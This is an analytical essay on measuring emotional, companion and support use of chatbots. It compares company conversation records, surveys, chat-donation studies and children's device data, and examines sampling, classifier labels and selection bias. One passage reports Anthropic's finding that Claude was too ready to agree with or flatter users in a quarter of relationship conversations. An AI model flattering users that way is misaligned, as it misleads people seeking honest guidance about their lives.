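OpenAI's 1.9% therefore includes some messages with little emotional content and leaves out some that RAND's question about advice when "stressed" would have counted. Requests for an AI girlfriend are in the same category as conversations with a Klingon character, so the 0.4% combines messages from people who want a partner with messages from people playing a game. If every message in all three categories came from someone seeking support or company, the total would still be only about 4.3%, plus any such messages classified under health and other topics.

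The model is instructed to choose the single topic most relevant to the latest message, and it receives at most the ten messages before that one. If a woman describes her father's death, discusses the funeral for a dozen messages, and then asks for a reading, the model does not receive her description of the death.

According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the researchers first drew conversations at random and then picked one message from each. A conversation of 200 messages was therefore as likely to be sampled as a conversation of one. This makes the 1.9% more comparable to Anthropic's share of conversations than it first appears, but it may understate the share of all messages that were emotional. If 2% of conversations were emotional and they were three times as long as the others, they would contain nearly 6% of all messages.

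### "Expressing" and emotional use

OpenAI also sorted messages by what the user was trying to do, and classed 11% as "expressing". Its instructions define this category only as messages that neither ask for information nor request a task, so it is a poor measure of emotional use. "Thanks, that worked" would count as expressing, but "My wife is mad at me, what should I do?" would count as asking.

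Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT*, narrowed the definition of expressive use to sharing emotions, statements or reflections and put the rest in a separate category. Their data were the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 202,590 conversations in all. By the end of the study period, in early 2026, roughly a fifth of conversations in each country were mainly expressive.

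A narrower definition should have produced a lower figure than OpenAI's 11%, so something else must have raised the figure. The conversations were more recent, and the participants did paid tasks online, often while studying. Expressive use also seems to grow with experience. Among 449 people with long histories, the expressive share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three.

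One of the researchers then read 400 of the expressive conversations, 100 from each country. Nearly all combined emotional expression with a request for information, advice or help with a task. One Indian user described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable in India. Labels that separate feelings from requests will often misclassify such a conversation, or classify it by whichever part the model weights more heavily. One person did the reading informally, so it is better evidence of what these conversations are like than of how common each kind is.

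### Users missing from the records

Neither company's study covers children. Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18, and Deming told Harvard (2025) that the ChatGPT analysis excluded minors. Some teenagers who gave a false age are presumably in the records as adults, but nobody can identify them. The 1.9% and 2.9% figures therefore can't confirm or contradict any survey of teenagers, although people often compare them with Common Sense Media's 72%.

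The ChatGPT paper also excluded logged-out users and those with business or education accounts. Anthropic studied only its Free and Pro accounts. Leaving out business accounts probably raises the measured share of emotional use, since people mostly use them for work.

OpenAI's Signals, a regularly updated set of usage data, uses the same labels as the ChatGPT paper. Both exclude deleted conversations, banned accounts, and people who have opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their chats. A man who talks to ChatGPT about an affair has more reason than most to opt out or delete the chat. Records may therefore show a form of social desirability bias, in which people remove embarrassing conversations rather than deny them to a pollster.

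### Why a forum ranking put therapy first

In April 2025, the *Harvard Business Review* published a ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders that put "therapy and companionship" first among the uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders compiled the ranking from posts on online forums such as Reddit and Quora, so it does not necessarily contradict the company records.

People post on forums about things they think will interest others. A person who feels that a chatbot saved her marriage may well post about it, but hardly anyone would post about rewording an email, even after doing it 50 times. The posts could also be about any product, including companion apps, which do not appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's records. The ranking shows which uses people find worth discussing, but not how often they happen.

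A ranking also depends on how its author divides the categories. Therapy and companionship rank higher when they are combined into one category, and office work ranks lower when it is split into emails, reports and spreadsheets.

United Nations University used the ChatGPT figures to argue against the idea that "AI is becoming our therapist and companion", concluding that most users treat ChatGPT as a tool and not a friend. This may be true, but the figures don't show it, because they are shares of messages, not of users.

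### From conversations to people

The share of conversations that are affective can differ widely from the share of users who have them. Suppose 1,000 people have 20 conversations each and 2.9% of the 20,000 conversations, or 580, are affective. If they all came from 29 people who talked about nothing else, the user share would be 2.9%. If they came from 580 people who had one each, it would be 58%. Anthropic's total would be the same in both cases.

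If affective conversations were spread randomly among users, about 44% of the 1,000 people would have at least one. The real share is probably lower, because some people have many more of these conversations than others. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and MIT, found that a small group of users accounted for much of this use.

Pew found that 20% of American adults who use chatbots do so for emotional support or advice, which is well within this range. In the example, that would be 200 people with about three affective conversations each. The 20% from the survey and the 2.9% from conversation records can therefore both be right, even before allowing for differences in wording.

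The range of possible user shares gets wider over longer periods. If the same 1,000 people each had 240 conversations in a year, 2.9% would be 6,960 conversations, enough for everyone to have had several. The conversation share would still be 2.9%, but the highest possible user share would rise from 58% to 100%.

The user share can also be lower than the conversation share if people who confide in chatbots use them more than others do. Ten people with 58 affective conversations each could account for all 580, which would make the user share 1%. Use was uneven in the histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, with an average of 162 conversations per person and a median of 60.

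Anthropic's sample contained an average of no more than 1.15 conversations per user in each affective category, so a few very active people did not produce the result. But this doesn't mean that most people had only one such conversation, because a random sample includes only some of each person's conversations.

The number of affective conversations missing from the sample depends on what share of all Claude conversations Anthropic sampled. If it sampled one in five, an average of 1.15 affective conversations per user in the sample would fit users who each had about two during the 13 days. If it sampled one in 50, the same average would fit users who each had about 15, or more than one a day. Anthropic notes that heavy users may exist even though they don't dominate the sample.

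### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published figures that count people as well as messages. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gives the shares of weekly active users and of messages that showed signs of serious distress or unusually strong attachment.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
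| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide row compares slightly different things, because the user figure covers only explicit signs and the message figure includes implicit ones.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, although both come from the same company's records, so the message figures alone would make the problem look much rarer.

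The two attachment figures also give a rough estimate of how often these users' messages showed attachment. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day from about 700 million weekly users, or roughly 26 messages per user per week. If that average held in October, the users showing strong attachment sent about five messages a week that revealed it. This is only an approximation, because OpenAI may not have classified users and messages in exactly the same way.

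OpenAI's 0.15% estimate covers only worrying patterns of use, such as an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships or obligations. A person who chats happily with ChatGPT every evening and also sees friends should not count. The 0.15% is therefore not evidence that Pew's 4% of adults who use chatbots for companionship is too high.

Weekly figures also miss people whose crisis came in another week. The yearly total could be anywhere from about the same as the weekly figure to many times larger, depending on how many people were in crisis in more than one week.

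OpenAI acknowledges that these estimates are very sensitive to mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, that would add 0.1 percentage points, two-thirds of the 0.15%. The estimates are good enough to show that many people are affected, but not whether a rise from 0.15% to 0.2% is real.

### More recent figures

Anthropic's most recent figure on personal conversations is from March and April 2026, when 6% of the conversations it sampled sought personal guidance. Anthropic started with 1 million conversations and kept only one per user, which left about 639,000. Each person therefore counts only once, but the 6% is still not the share of users who ask for guidance, because someone whose one remaining conversation was about a spreadsheet may have asked about a divorce the day before.

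The guidance study's 6% includes practical questions, such as whether to take a job or how to pay off a debt, so the increase from 2.9% does not show that emotional use has doubled. Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Guidance on relationships was therefore about 0.7% of all the conversations.

That 0.7% does not show a decline either. The researchers assigned each conversation only to its main topic, so a question about leaving a job because of a bullying manager might count under careers. A conversation about a bereavement would not count at all if the person wanted to talk but didn't ask what to do.

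The share of conversations on a topic is also a poor guide to its risk. Anthropic found that Claude was too ready to agree with or flatter the user in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. Anthropic chose to work on relationships, although health and careers each came up more often.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The most common severe harm they measured was a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

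Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to examining one conversation at a time. This made dependence especially hard to study, because it is often visible only when someone comes back repeatedly. If someone asked Claude every night for permission to go out, each conversation might look unremarkable on its own.

For ChatGPT, the newest data are in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026. Its charts combine relationships, role-play and small talk into one group, "self-expression", so a rise in that group could mean that more people were confiding in ChatGPT or only that more were making small talk with it. Signals also samples messages directly instead of choosing one from each conversation, so its percentages are not strictly comparable with those in the 2025 paper. The 1.9% remains the clearest published figure for relationships and personal reflection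 on ChatGPT, but it is now more than a year old.

### The case for company records and its limits

OpenAI (2026) argues that, without consistent data, "isolated anecdotes" can drive public debate about AI. That is a fair point about emotional use, where a few tragic cases and some startling survey results have received most of the attention. Conversation records also cover far more people than any survey, can show changes from month to month, and don't require users to decide whether they have a "companion".

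The main objection is that the companies choose what to publish. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review. Guo's article, *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, describes the AI Observatory, which Reuel co-leads. The project analyses real conversations on a public platform to help fill that gap.

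Anthropic and OpenAI choose which results to publish, but some of those results are unflattering. Anthropic reported that its own model agreed excessively with users about relationships, and OpenAI published an estimate that implies over a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Still, an outsider who suspects that the 2.9% is too low can't change the definition and rerun the count. The companies also decide which questions to ask, and neither has published the share of its users who seek emotional support in a given month, although both could presumably calculate it.

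In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses designed by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes the results as probably the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude conversations. They were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked, but Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude.

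The arrangement is an improvement, but Anthropic still drew the samples, ran the analysis and removed a small part of the results before sharing them. In its guidance to the researchers, Anthropic warned that the descriptions its model writes for groups of conversations tend to "assume the worst", and that it had not validated the method for judging users' emotional states. It recommended using fixed categories, rather than these descriptions, to estimate how common something is.

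The other main problem is that each company sees only its own product, which outside access would not change. A woman who writes code with Claude at work and talks to a Replika at night appears in Anthropic's records as a purely practical user. If she also asks ChatGPT about her marriage, OpenAI sees that conversation but not the ones with Replika. Claude's figures are especially likely to understate companion use, because most people use it for work and Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic role-play. Anthropic warns that platforms built for companionship or role-play may show very different patterns, and even perfect figures for Claude and ChatGPT would not measure use of those platforms.

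## Studies that compare users' answers with their conversations

Company records of chatbot conversations don't show what people think of the chatbot, and surveys don't show what people type to it. A few studies have collected both survey answers and conversations from the same people, so they can check whether someone who calls a chatbot a tool also confides in it. Answers and conversations differ most for Character.AI, where 12%, 51% or 93% of the people studied are companion users, depending on the measure.

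### Three measures of Character.AI users

Zhang and colleagues enrolled 2,836 people through Prolific. Of these, 1,417 were eligible, meaning they were native English speakers in the United States who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three characters. Among those eligible, 1,131 completed the survey and 237 also donated chats. The results therefore describe fairly committed users.

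| Measure | What counts as companion use | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Choosing "Social/Relational" from a list | 1,131 | 11.8% |
| Relationship in their own words | At least one companion-like description | 1,131 | 51% |
| Donated chats | At least one companion-like session | 237 | 92.9% |

The first question asked people to pick one "primary use" of character chatbots from productivity, entertainment, social or relational use, curiosity and "other". *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), the version of the study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, explains that the researchers renamed the social option "companionship" in their analysis. Respondents saw chatbots described more formally, as a "personal, human-like means of interaction with social value". The option also covered using chatbots to strengthen social interactions with other people,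 so someone practising small talk for a new job could choose it without wanting a chatbot's company.

The second question asked people to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords and offered four examples: friend, system, partner and tool. "Friend" and "partner" suggest companionship, so a respondent in a hurry could copy one and be counted as a companion user. A language model, GPT-4o, then sorted the answers and could put each in several categories, so "friend and tool" counted as both companionship and productivity. About 41% of participants gave answers that fitted more than one category, which helps explain why this measure finds so many more companion users than the first.

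Some people also named social use as their main purpose but didn't describe a companion-like relationship. Among people who had not chosen the social option, 46.8% described such a relationship. By subtraction, about one in five of those who had chosen it did not.

For the third measure, Llama 3 summarised each donated session in at most two sentences, and GPT-4o assigned the summary to a single category. This was stricter than the keyword rule, but one companion-like session was still enough to count the user. Donors shared about 20 sessions each, with about 100 messages per session. If one session in eight were companion-like, and these sessions were spread at random, about 93% of people with 20 sessions would have at least one. The 92.9% figure is therefore compatible with companionship being a small part of what most donors did.

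Zhang and colleagues report that 47.8% of users who had not chosen the social option had at least one companion-like conversation. This figure and the 92.9% can't both describe the same donors. Donors were about as likely as other participants to have chosen the social option, so even if everyone who chose it had such a conversation, only about 54% of donors would have had one.

The other figure, 80.3%, is reported as the share of donated sessions that involved seeking emotional and social support, but it is almost certainly the share of *donors* who had at least one such session. The share of sessions could be far lower. The figure comes from a list of six topics in the 2025 version of the paper, which had 244 donors, and all six percentages match whole numbers of donors (80.3% is 196 people). Percentages of the 4,363 sessions would be very unlikely to match in all six cases. Stanford HAI's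 *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from the university's AI institute, repeats the figure as a share of sessions.

### Under-reporting or role-play

One possible explanation for the gap between 11.8% and 92.9% is that people under-report companion use, because it embarrasses them or because they don't think of it as companionship. Another is that the classifier counts role-play and small talk as companionship.

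The best evidence for under-reporting comes from a separate analysis of what users revealed about themselves. Llama 3 found plenty of personal material even though the researchers had instructed it to ignore anything a user said while playing a fictional character, unless the user was sharing real experiences. Among conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Some donors were clearly confiding in the characters, and because so few participants chose the social option, many of these donors had probably chosen entertainment.

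However, the instructions for sorting whole sessions had no such rule about role-play. GPT-4o had to infer the most likely category if the summary did not state a purpose, and it had no "none of these" option. It also had little information, because Llama 3 left names, including the character's, out of its summaries to protect privacy. The summaries could describe both a user flirting with a famous vampire and a user confiding in an invented boyfriend as someone who "interacts with the chatbot as a romantic partner".

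The published examples suggest that such confusion happens. The researchers give three randomly selected summaries for the topic of emotional support. One describes a neglectful childhood and another describes depression. In the third, the user asks "a wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy and for help with their role in an ongoing conflict, which sounds much more like a fantasy story than a problem in the user's own life. Three examples are too few to establish an error rate, but they are a reason to check the topic labels.

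Three people checked GPT-4o's session labels and agreed with 93% of them on average. However, they were judging labels the model had already assigned, under definitions that don't say how to treat a love story. Even a small error rate also matters a lot when one companion-like session is enough to make a donor count as a companion user. If the model wrongly labelled 5% of all other sessions as companion-like, a donor with 20 sessions and no companion use would have a 64% chance of being counted as a companion user.

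In the 2025 version of the study, users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to choose the social option, but they did not have a larger share of companion-like sessions. If the chats simply revealed what people were too embarrassed to admit, the link with isolation should probably appear in the chats too, although 244 donors may be too few to detect a weak link. However, all three measures of companionship were associated with lower well-being, so the chat labels probably capture more than harmless storytelling.

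The 92.9% figure overestimates how many people treat a chatbot as company, and the 11.8% figure underestimates it because it leaves out everyone whose main reason for using one is something else. The 51% figure is not more accurate just because it lies between them. A better estimate would count only donors who talked about their own lives in several companion-like sessions, and the researchers already have the data for it.

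### Who donates their chats

Chat donation lets researchers study conversations without a company's cooperation and survey the same people. It also takes a lot of effort from participants, who in this study had to install a browser extension, export their chats, remove anything they wanted to keep private and upload the file. About one in five did this, for $20 on top of the $4 they received for the survey.

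Donors were more willing than other participants to share personal matters with chatbots, had used Character.AI for longer, were more often single and had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues write that donors were also more intensive users, but their regression table shows that people were less likely to donate the more chatbots were part of their daily lives. The heaviest users may have had too many conversations to look through, or too much in them that they wanted to keep private.

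These differences could bias the 92.9% in either direction. People who are open with chatbots probably have more companion-like sessions, which would raise the figure, while leaving out the most intensive users would probably lower it. Donors could also hold back embarrassing conversations. The researchers say participants chose which conversations to share, although Stanford HAI describes the donated transcripts as complete. The researchers adjusted their well-being analyses for who donated, but did not adjust the 92.9%.

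### ChatGPT users' answers and records

OpenAI can match survey answers to its own ChatGPT records, so it doesn't need users to donate data. It did this with MIT for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which studied people who used Advanced Voice Mode to talk to ChatGPT aloud. One group was made up of heavy users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. The other was a random sample of voice mode users.

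The researchers ran 25 automated yes-or-no tests on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. Five broad tests checked for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. If a broad test was positive, the program ran narrower ones, such as whether the user expressed affection or ChatGPT used a pet name. The tests checked for emotional signals rather than the purpose of a conversation, so the results don't measure the share of companion users. For example, "Thank you for being here" is one of the listed signs of affectionate or appreciative language.

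A pop-up survey in November 2024 drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from the random sample. The two groups gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. Their conversations differed more, with heavy users triggering every test more often and some more than twice as often. The survey alone would have made the groups look more alike than their conversations did, although the people who answered it may not have been typical of either group.

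The researchers could compare survey answers directly with conversations for about 400 people. Those who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" had more conversations with signs of loneliness, vulnerability or dependence. They also more often expressed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to ChatGPT.

Self-described attachment did agree with emotional signals in the conversations, at least on average. Part of the agreement was built in, because one test for loneliness counts calling the chatbot a friend as a sign. The averages also don't show how well the two matched for individuals, and some people who denied any friendship may have had very emotional conversations. Still, a plain question about friendship seems to measure something real. It may have worked better than Character.AI's forced choice because people could agree or disagree without ranking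 friendship against other uses, and because the researchers compared their answers with the share of their conversations that were emotional.

Among about 6,000 heavy voice users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most tests rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The signals appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each test, so the top 600 or so could differ from test to test. Each top tenth was drawn from heavy voice users, so it represents a far smaller share of all ChatGPT users.

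An average can hide emotional use that is concentrated in a small group. If a tenth of users had emotional signals in half of their conversations and the rest had them in 1%, the average across users would be about 6%, which describes neither group.

### What the trial adds

In the same project, the researchers recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day trial, and 981 completed it. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or to one of two voice personalities, and to personal topics, practical topics or topics they chose themselves.

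People assigned to personal topics triggered the tests more often, which is unsurprising because one of their tasks was to ask ChatGPT to help them reflect on their most treasured memory. They were having emotional conversations because a researcher had told them to. The tests can detect emotional content in conversation records, but they can't show whether the person went to ChatGPT for support, drifted into the subject or was doing a task.

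The trial also helps explain why voice conversations look more emotional than text ones. In a preliminary analysis of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most tests were positive 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice made users more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice, so results from the voice users in the main study are likely to overstate emotional use among ChatGPT users in general.

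Participants' answers also agreed with their conversations in the trial. Those who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional signals, as did those who used ChatGPT the longest, who also reported more emotional dependence by the end. Conversation length may explain some of this, because a single message that triggered a test was enough for a conversation to count as emotional, and longer conversations have more chances of a false trigger. The researchers ran a separate analysis to adjust for this.

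### The same kind of users a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later to find out whether people who come for entertainment later stay for company, which a single survey can't show. Of the 439 who responded to the follow-up, 108 had stopped using Character.AI.

The researchers dropped the forced choice from the second survey because so many people had several uses. Participants instead rated how much they used Character.AI for each purpose. This is a better question, but the change means the two surveys can't show whether the share of participants who use it mainly for companionship has risen.

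The question about relationships stayed the same, but among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number describing some form of companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). Some of this rise may come from people giving fuller answers, because the number who described several kinds of use also rose, from 153 to 180. When the researchers sorted the descriptions into finer types, "supportive companion" rose only from 40.2% to 42.3%, and romantic or intimate partners from 3.3% to 3.6%.

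The rise also depends on leaving out the people who quit. The 217 companion users are 66% of those who continued but 49% of all 439 who returned. If companion use had initially been as common among the people who quit as among the rest, it would have fallen slightly in the whole group, from about 52% to 49%. A single survey of current users in the second year would have produced the 66% figure because it would have excluded everyone who had quit.

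People moved towards companionship over time. Those who used chatbots most intensively in the first survey rated companionship higher a year later, even after the researchers controlled for their original main use. Someone classed as an entertainment user in a single survey may therefore be becoming a companion user.

Following people over time also creates a selection problem. Only 37% of the original participants returned for the second survey, mainly because about 60% were no longer active on Prolific. Intensive users were less likely to return, and people with low well-being were more likely to. This probably explains some of the difference in average life satisfaction, which was 4.99 out of 7 for everyone in the first survey and 4.41 for those in the second.

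Agreement with the statement "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots" fell from 4.03 to 2.84 out of 7, a much larger drop than for statements about daily use. The loss of the keenest users could also explain part of this drop. If pride really did fall that far, people may have become less willing to admit companion use to a pollster, and surveys could then show a decline in use that never happened.

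## Records from children's phones

Anthropic and OpenAI leave children out of their usage studies, so records of children's chatbot use have to come from the children's own devices. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analysed app use on the phones and tablets of 6,488 US children aged 4 to 17. It found that 31.9% had used a generative AI app. The share was 50% among those aged 15 to 17 and 20% among those aged 10 to 12.

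Phone records don't depend on children's memory of their screen time, which is unreliable. In a large US study of adolescents, children's estimates of their screen time correlated at only 0.49 with data from a monitoring app, according to *Social media use, smoking expectancies, and nicotine experimentation in early adolescents*. This means the children's answers account for about a quarter of the variation in recorded use. But app records show only that a child opened ChatGPT, not whether the child wanted help with homework or advice about a friend.

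### A parental monitoring app as the source

The records came from Aura, a US company that sells software for monitoring children's devices. Parents install its app, which includes an optional keyboard that logs which app the child is typing in. Researchers use such keyboards on iPhones to get around restrictions in Apple's operating system, as *Longitudinal patterns of digital parenting restrictions and adolescent screen use* explains. For ChatGPT, Aura also used internet traffic data, so its count of ChatGPT users may be more complete than its counts for other apps.

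The study ran from September 2024 to April 2025, excluding the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, and covered an average of 141 days per child. Five of the eight researchers worked for Aura, including both who did the statistical analysis. Aura sells monitoring software, so it benefits when parents worry about chatbots, though most of the study's results are not very alarming.

Maheux and colleagues write that their approach "removes self-selection bias", because no family had to volunteer for research. But the parents had chosen to pay for monitoring, at about $5 to $16 a month, and only children with the keyboard switched on were included. Strict parents may limit AI use, and children who know about the monitoring may avoid it, which would lower the figures. Other parents may have bought the software because their child was already online too much, which would raise the figures. Aura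 knew little about the children except their year of birth, so the researchers couldn't weight the sample to match the country.

### Two minutes a day, but only among users

The study's mean of 2.37 minutes a day covers only the 2,072 children who had used an AI app. Across all 6,488 children, the mean is about 45 seconds a day.

Even among users, the mean is far above typical use. The median was 0.18 minutes a day, or 11 seconds, which adds up to about 25 minutes over 141 days. Half of the users averaged between 2 and 50 seconds a day. The standard deviation, 10.55 minutes, is more than four times the mean because a few children used AI apps far more than the rest. The heaviest user averaged almost three hours a day.

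According to the paper's summary, the heaviest users spent over 40 minutes a day on AI. This seems to be a weekend figure, which the researchers got by adding three standard deviations to the mean. The same calculation for all days gives 34 minutes. Neither figure shows how many children used AI that much. But users averaged only 2.37 minutes a day, so at most about 7% of them could have averaged 34 minutes, even if the rest had spent no time on AI. That is at most about 2% of all the children in the study, and the true share is probably much lower.

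These times may also be too low, because the keyboard detects typing but not reading. It may record only a few seconds for a child who types one line and spends five minutes reading the reply.

The records show when children use AI better than any survey can. One child in eight had used an AI app between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., which few children could reliably report. Some of them may have been lonely and others may have been doing schoolwork, but the records don't show which.

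### How many used companion apps

ChatGPT was the most common AI app, with 1,632 users, or 25.2% of all the children. Gauth, a homework helper, was second with 219. Gemini had 60 and Microsoft Copilot had 49.

The researchers classed seven of the 17 apps with at least ten users as companion apps, based on how their makers market them. PolyBuzz had 172 users, Character.AI 128, Talkie 58, CHAI 28, SpicyChat 17, and Linky and Museland 10 each. Replika, which surveys often give as an example of a companion app, is not among the 17.

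The seven companion apps make up 41% of the apps on the list, but a much smaller share of children used them. If no child used more than one, the seven apps had 423 users, which is 20% of AI app users and 6.5% of all the children. If every user of the other six also used PolyBuzz, the share of all children would be 2.7%.

Even if all 423 were teenagers, they would make up only about one in eight of the study's 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions is very unlikely to refer to apps like these, unless families who buy monitoring software are extremely unusual.

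### Why surveys find more users

In the Aura records, 45% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI app, while 64% of US teenagers told Pew that they use chatbots. Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, reports in *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* that 67% of minors have used a chatbot or companion.

Some of the 19-point gap with Pew probably reflects growth in chatbot use, since Pew asked its question about six months after the Aura records end. The rest could easily come from use that the keyboard doesn't record. Such use would explain the whole gap if about a third of the teenagers with no recorded AI app had used a chatbot some other way, such as in a browser or on a school laptop.

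Maheux and colleagues find it reassuring that 51% of those aged 13 to 18 reported using chatbots in a 2024 survey, close to their own results. They also believe their figures are too low, because they left out browsers and because the monitoring app has built-in restrictions. If enough use went unrecorded, a sample of unusually keen AI users could still have produced a result close to the survey's.

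The missing use probably also differs from the recorded use, so it could distort estimates of emotional and companion use in several ways:

- Children often do homework in a browser, so leaving browsers out probably makes companionship look like a larger share of AI use than it is.
- The study did not count chatbots inside social apps, such as Snapchat's My AI. These may be a common place for casual chat. LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) quotes a Serbian teenager who probably first used AI on Snapchat because it needed no special app.
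- The keyboard does not capture spoken conversations, and a child can switch it off before typing something embarrassing.
- A parent or sibling may borrow the device. In a later study of Aura's records, eight of the AI users were supposedly one year old.

The gap for Character.AI is harder to explain. In Pew's survey, 9% of teenagers said they use it. Aura's records show 128 users, who would be under 4% of the 13- to 17-year-olds even if all of them were that age. Some teenagers may have used the website instead of the app, or had parents who blocked it. Others may have told Pew that they use Character.AI when they had only tried it.

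### The UK regulator's device studies

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, measures children's use of websites as well as apps. For its *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), software logged 28 days of phone, tablet and computer use by each of 701 children aged 8 to 14, between October 2025 and March 2026. *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2025) covers 692 children the previous winter, at about the same time as the Aura records. The table gives the share of children who used an AI app or service.

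| Age | US, Aura records, 2024–25 | UK, 2024–25 | UK, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 9% | 27% | 40% |
| 10–12 | 20% | 35% | 54% |
| 13–14 | 42% | 50% | 72% |

The UK figures for 2024–25 are higher than the US ones, although Ofcom followed each child for only four weeks. One reason is that Ofcom included websites. Another is that it counted a child as soon as an app or site opened, even by accident, whereas the Aura study required about a minute of typing. The gap is widest among the youngest children, who may be the most likely to open something by mistake.

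The last two columns can't show growth, because Ofcom changed how it recruited children and warns against comparing the two studies.

In the 2025–26 study, 55% of all the children visited an AI service, but this figure includes a lot of trivial use. The shares for the ten most popular services add up to only 58%, and many children must have used more than one of them, so a good part of the 55% visited only obscure services. The share who visited ChatGPT, 33%, is a better measure of chatbot use.

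The 55% is also close to the 56% of children who use AI in Ofcom's survey, as reported in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026). The match is partly a coincidence, because the survey covered children up to 17, and older children use AI more.

Only 2% of the children visited Character.AI and 2% visited PolyBuzz, but Character.AI's visitors averaged almost three hours over the four weeks and PolyBuzz's over two, compared with about one hour for ChatGPT's. For every 100 children, there were roughly 35 hours on ChatGPT and 10 on the two companion apps, so the companion apps had a larger share of the time than of the users. Their averages are uncertain because 2% of the sample is only about 14 children. One PolyBuzz user, a 13-year-old girl, spent 98 minutes on the app in a single day and used it on 24 of the 28 days. She may have been confiding in a character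 or writing an adventure story with one.

Ofcom does not sell monitoring software, and it weighted its sample to match UK children by age, sex and social class. It also removed 130 of its 831 recruits during the study because their data failed its checks, for instance when the device turned out to be a parent's. But the study's software could not measure Chromebooks, school computers or AI built into other services, and most children had only one device tracked.

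### What children typed

A second study based on Aura's software, *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, 2026), looked at the purpose of conversations. Six of its nine researchers were Aura employees. They used a language model to sort by theme what 3,363 children had typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. The model sorted 42,355 "app-days", each consisting of everything one child typed into one app in a day. An app-day could have several themes.

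| Theme | Share of AI app users | Share of app-days |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool | 83% | 62% |
| Friend-like conversation | 25% | 6% |
| Support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 12% | 3% |
| Support with anger or frustration | 8% | 1% |
| Romantic role-play | 15% | 8% |
| Sexual role-play | 16% | 15% |

Children who had friend-like conversations with a chatbot did so on an average of three app-days. Children who engaged in sexual role-play with one did so more often, on an average of about 12 app-days.

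All the children in this study used AI apps. If about a third of children in monitored families use them, as in the earlier study, about 8% of all children in such families would have friend-like conversations. The definition is also broad. One example of friend-like conversation is "How are you doing today?", and a child counted after a single instance in nine months.

Between 12% and 21% of the users had sought emotional support, depending on how many sought it for both sadness and anger. Pew's figure for teenage chatbot users, 18%, is in that range. The agreement is only rough, because the two samples differed in age and the study's examples of seeking support include "My parents are so annoying."

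Of the 852 children who had friend-like conversations, more than 450 had them on ChatGPT. Of the 417 who sought support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness, more than 250 sought it on ChatGPT.

The keyboard recorded only the children's side of each conversation, so the researchers could not tell whether the child or the chatbot had started a role-play. The labels are also imperfect. Two people labelling the same records agreed on 80% of them, and the model scored 0.81 against their agreed labels, where 1 is perfect.

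### Aura's publicity

Aura's own announcements about children and AI are much less reliable than the two papers. Aura (2025) announced in December that children use AI for companionship "42% of the time". The figure came from over 3,000 children and 42,000 days of activity, apparently the same records as in the study of what children typed. In that study, friend-like conversation and emotional support together account for at most 11% of app-days. Adding romantic, sexual and general role-play brings the total to 43%, but many app-days had more than one of these themes, so the true share is lower. Aura must have used a very broad definition of companionship or sorted the records differently.

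Axios' *AI companions* (2025) says that children "reported" using AI for companionship 42% of the time, and attributes related findings to "survey responses". Aura had labelled all of these results as device data.

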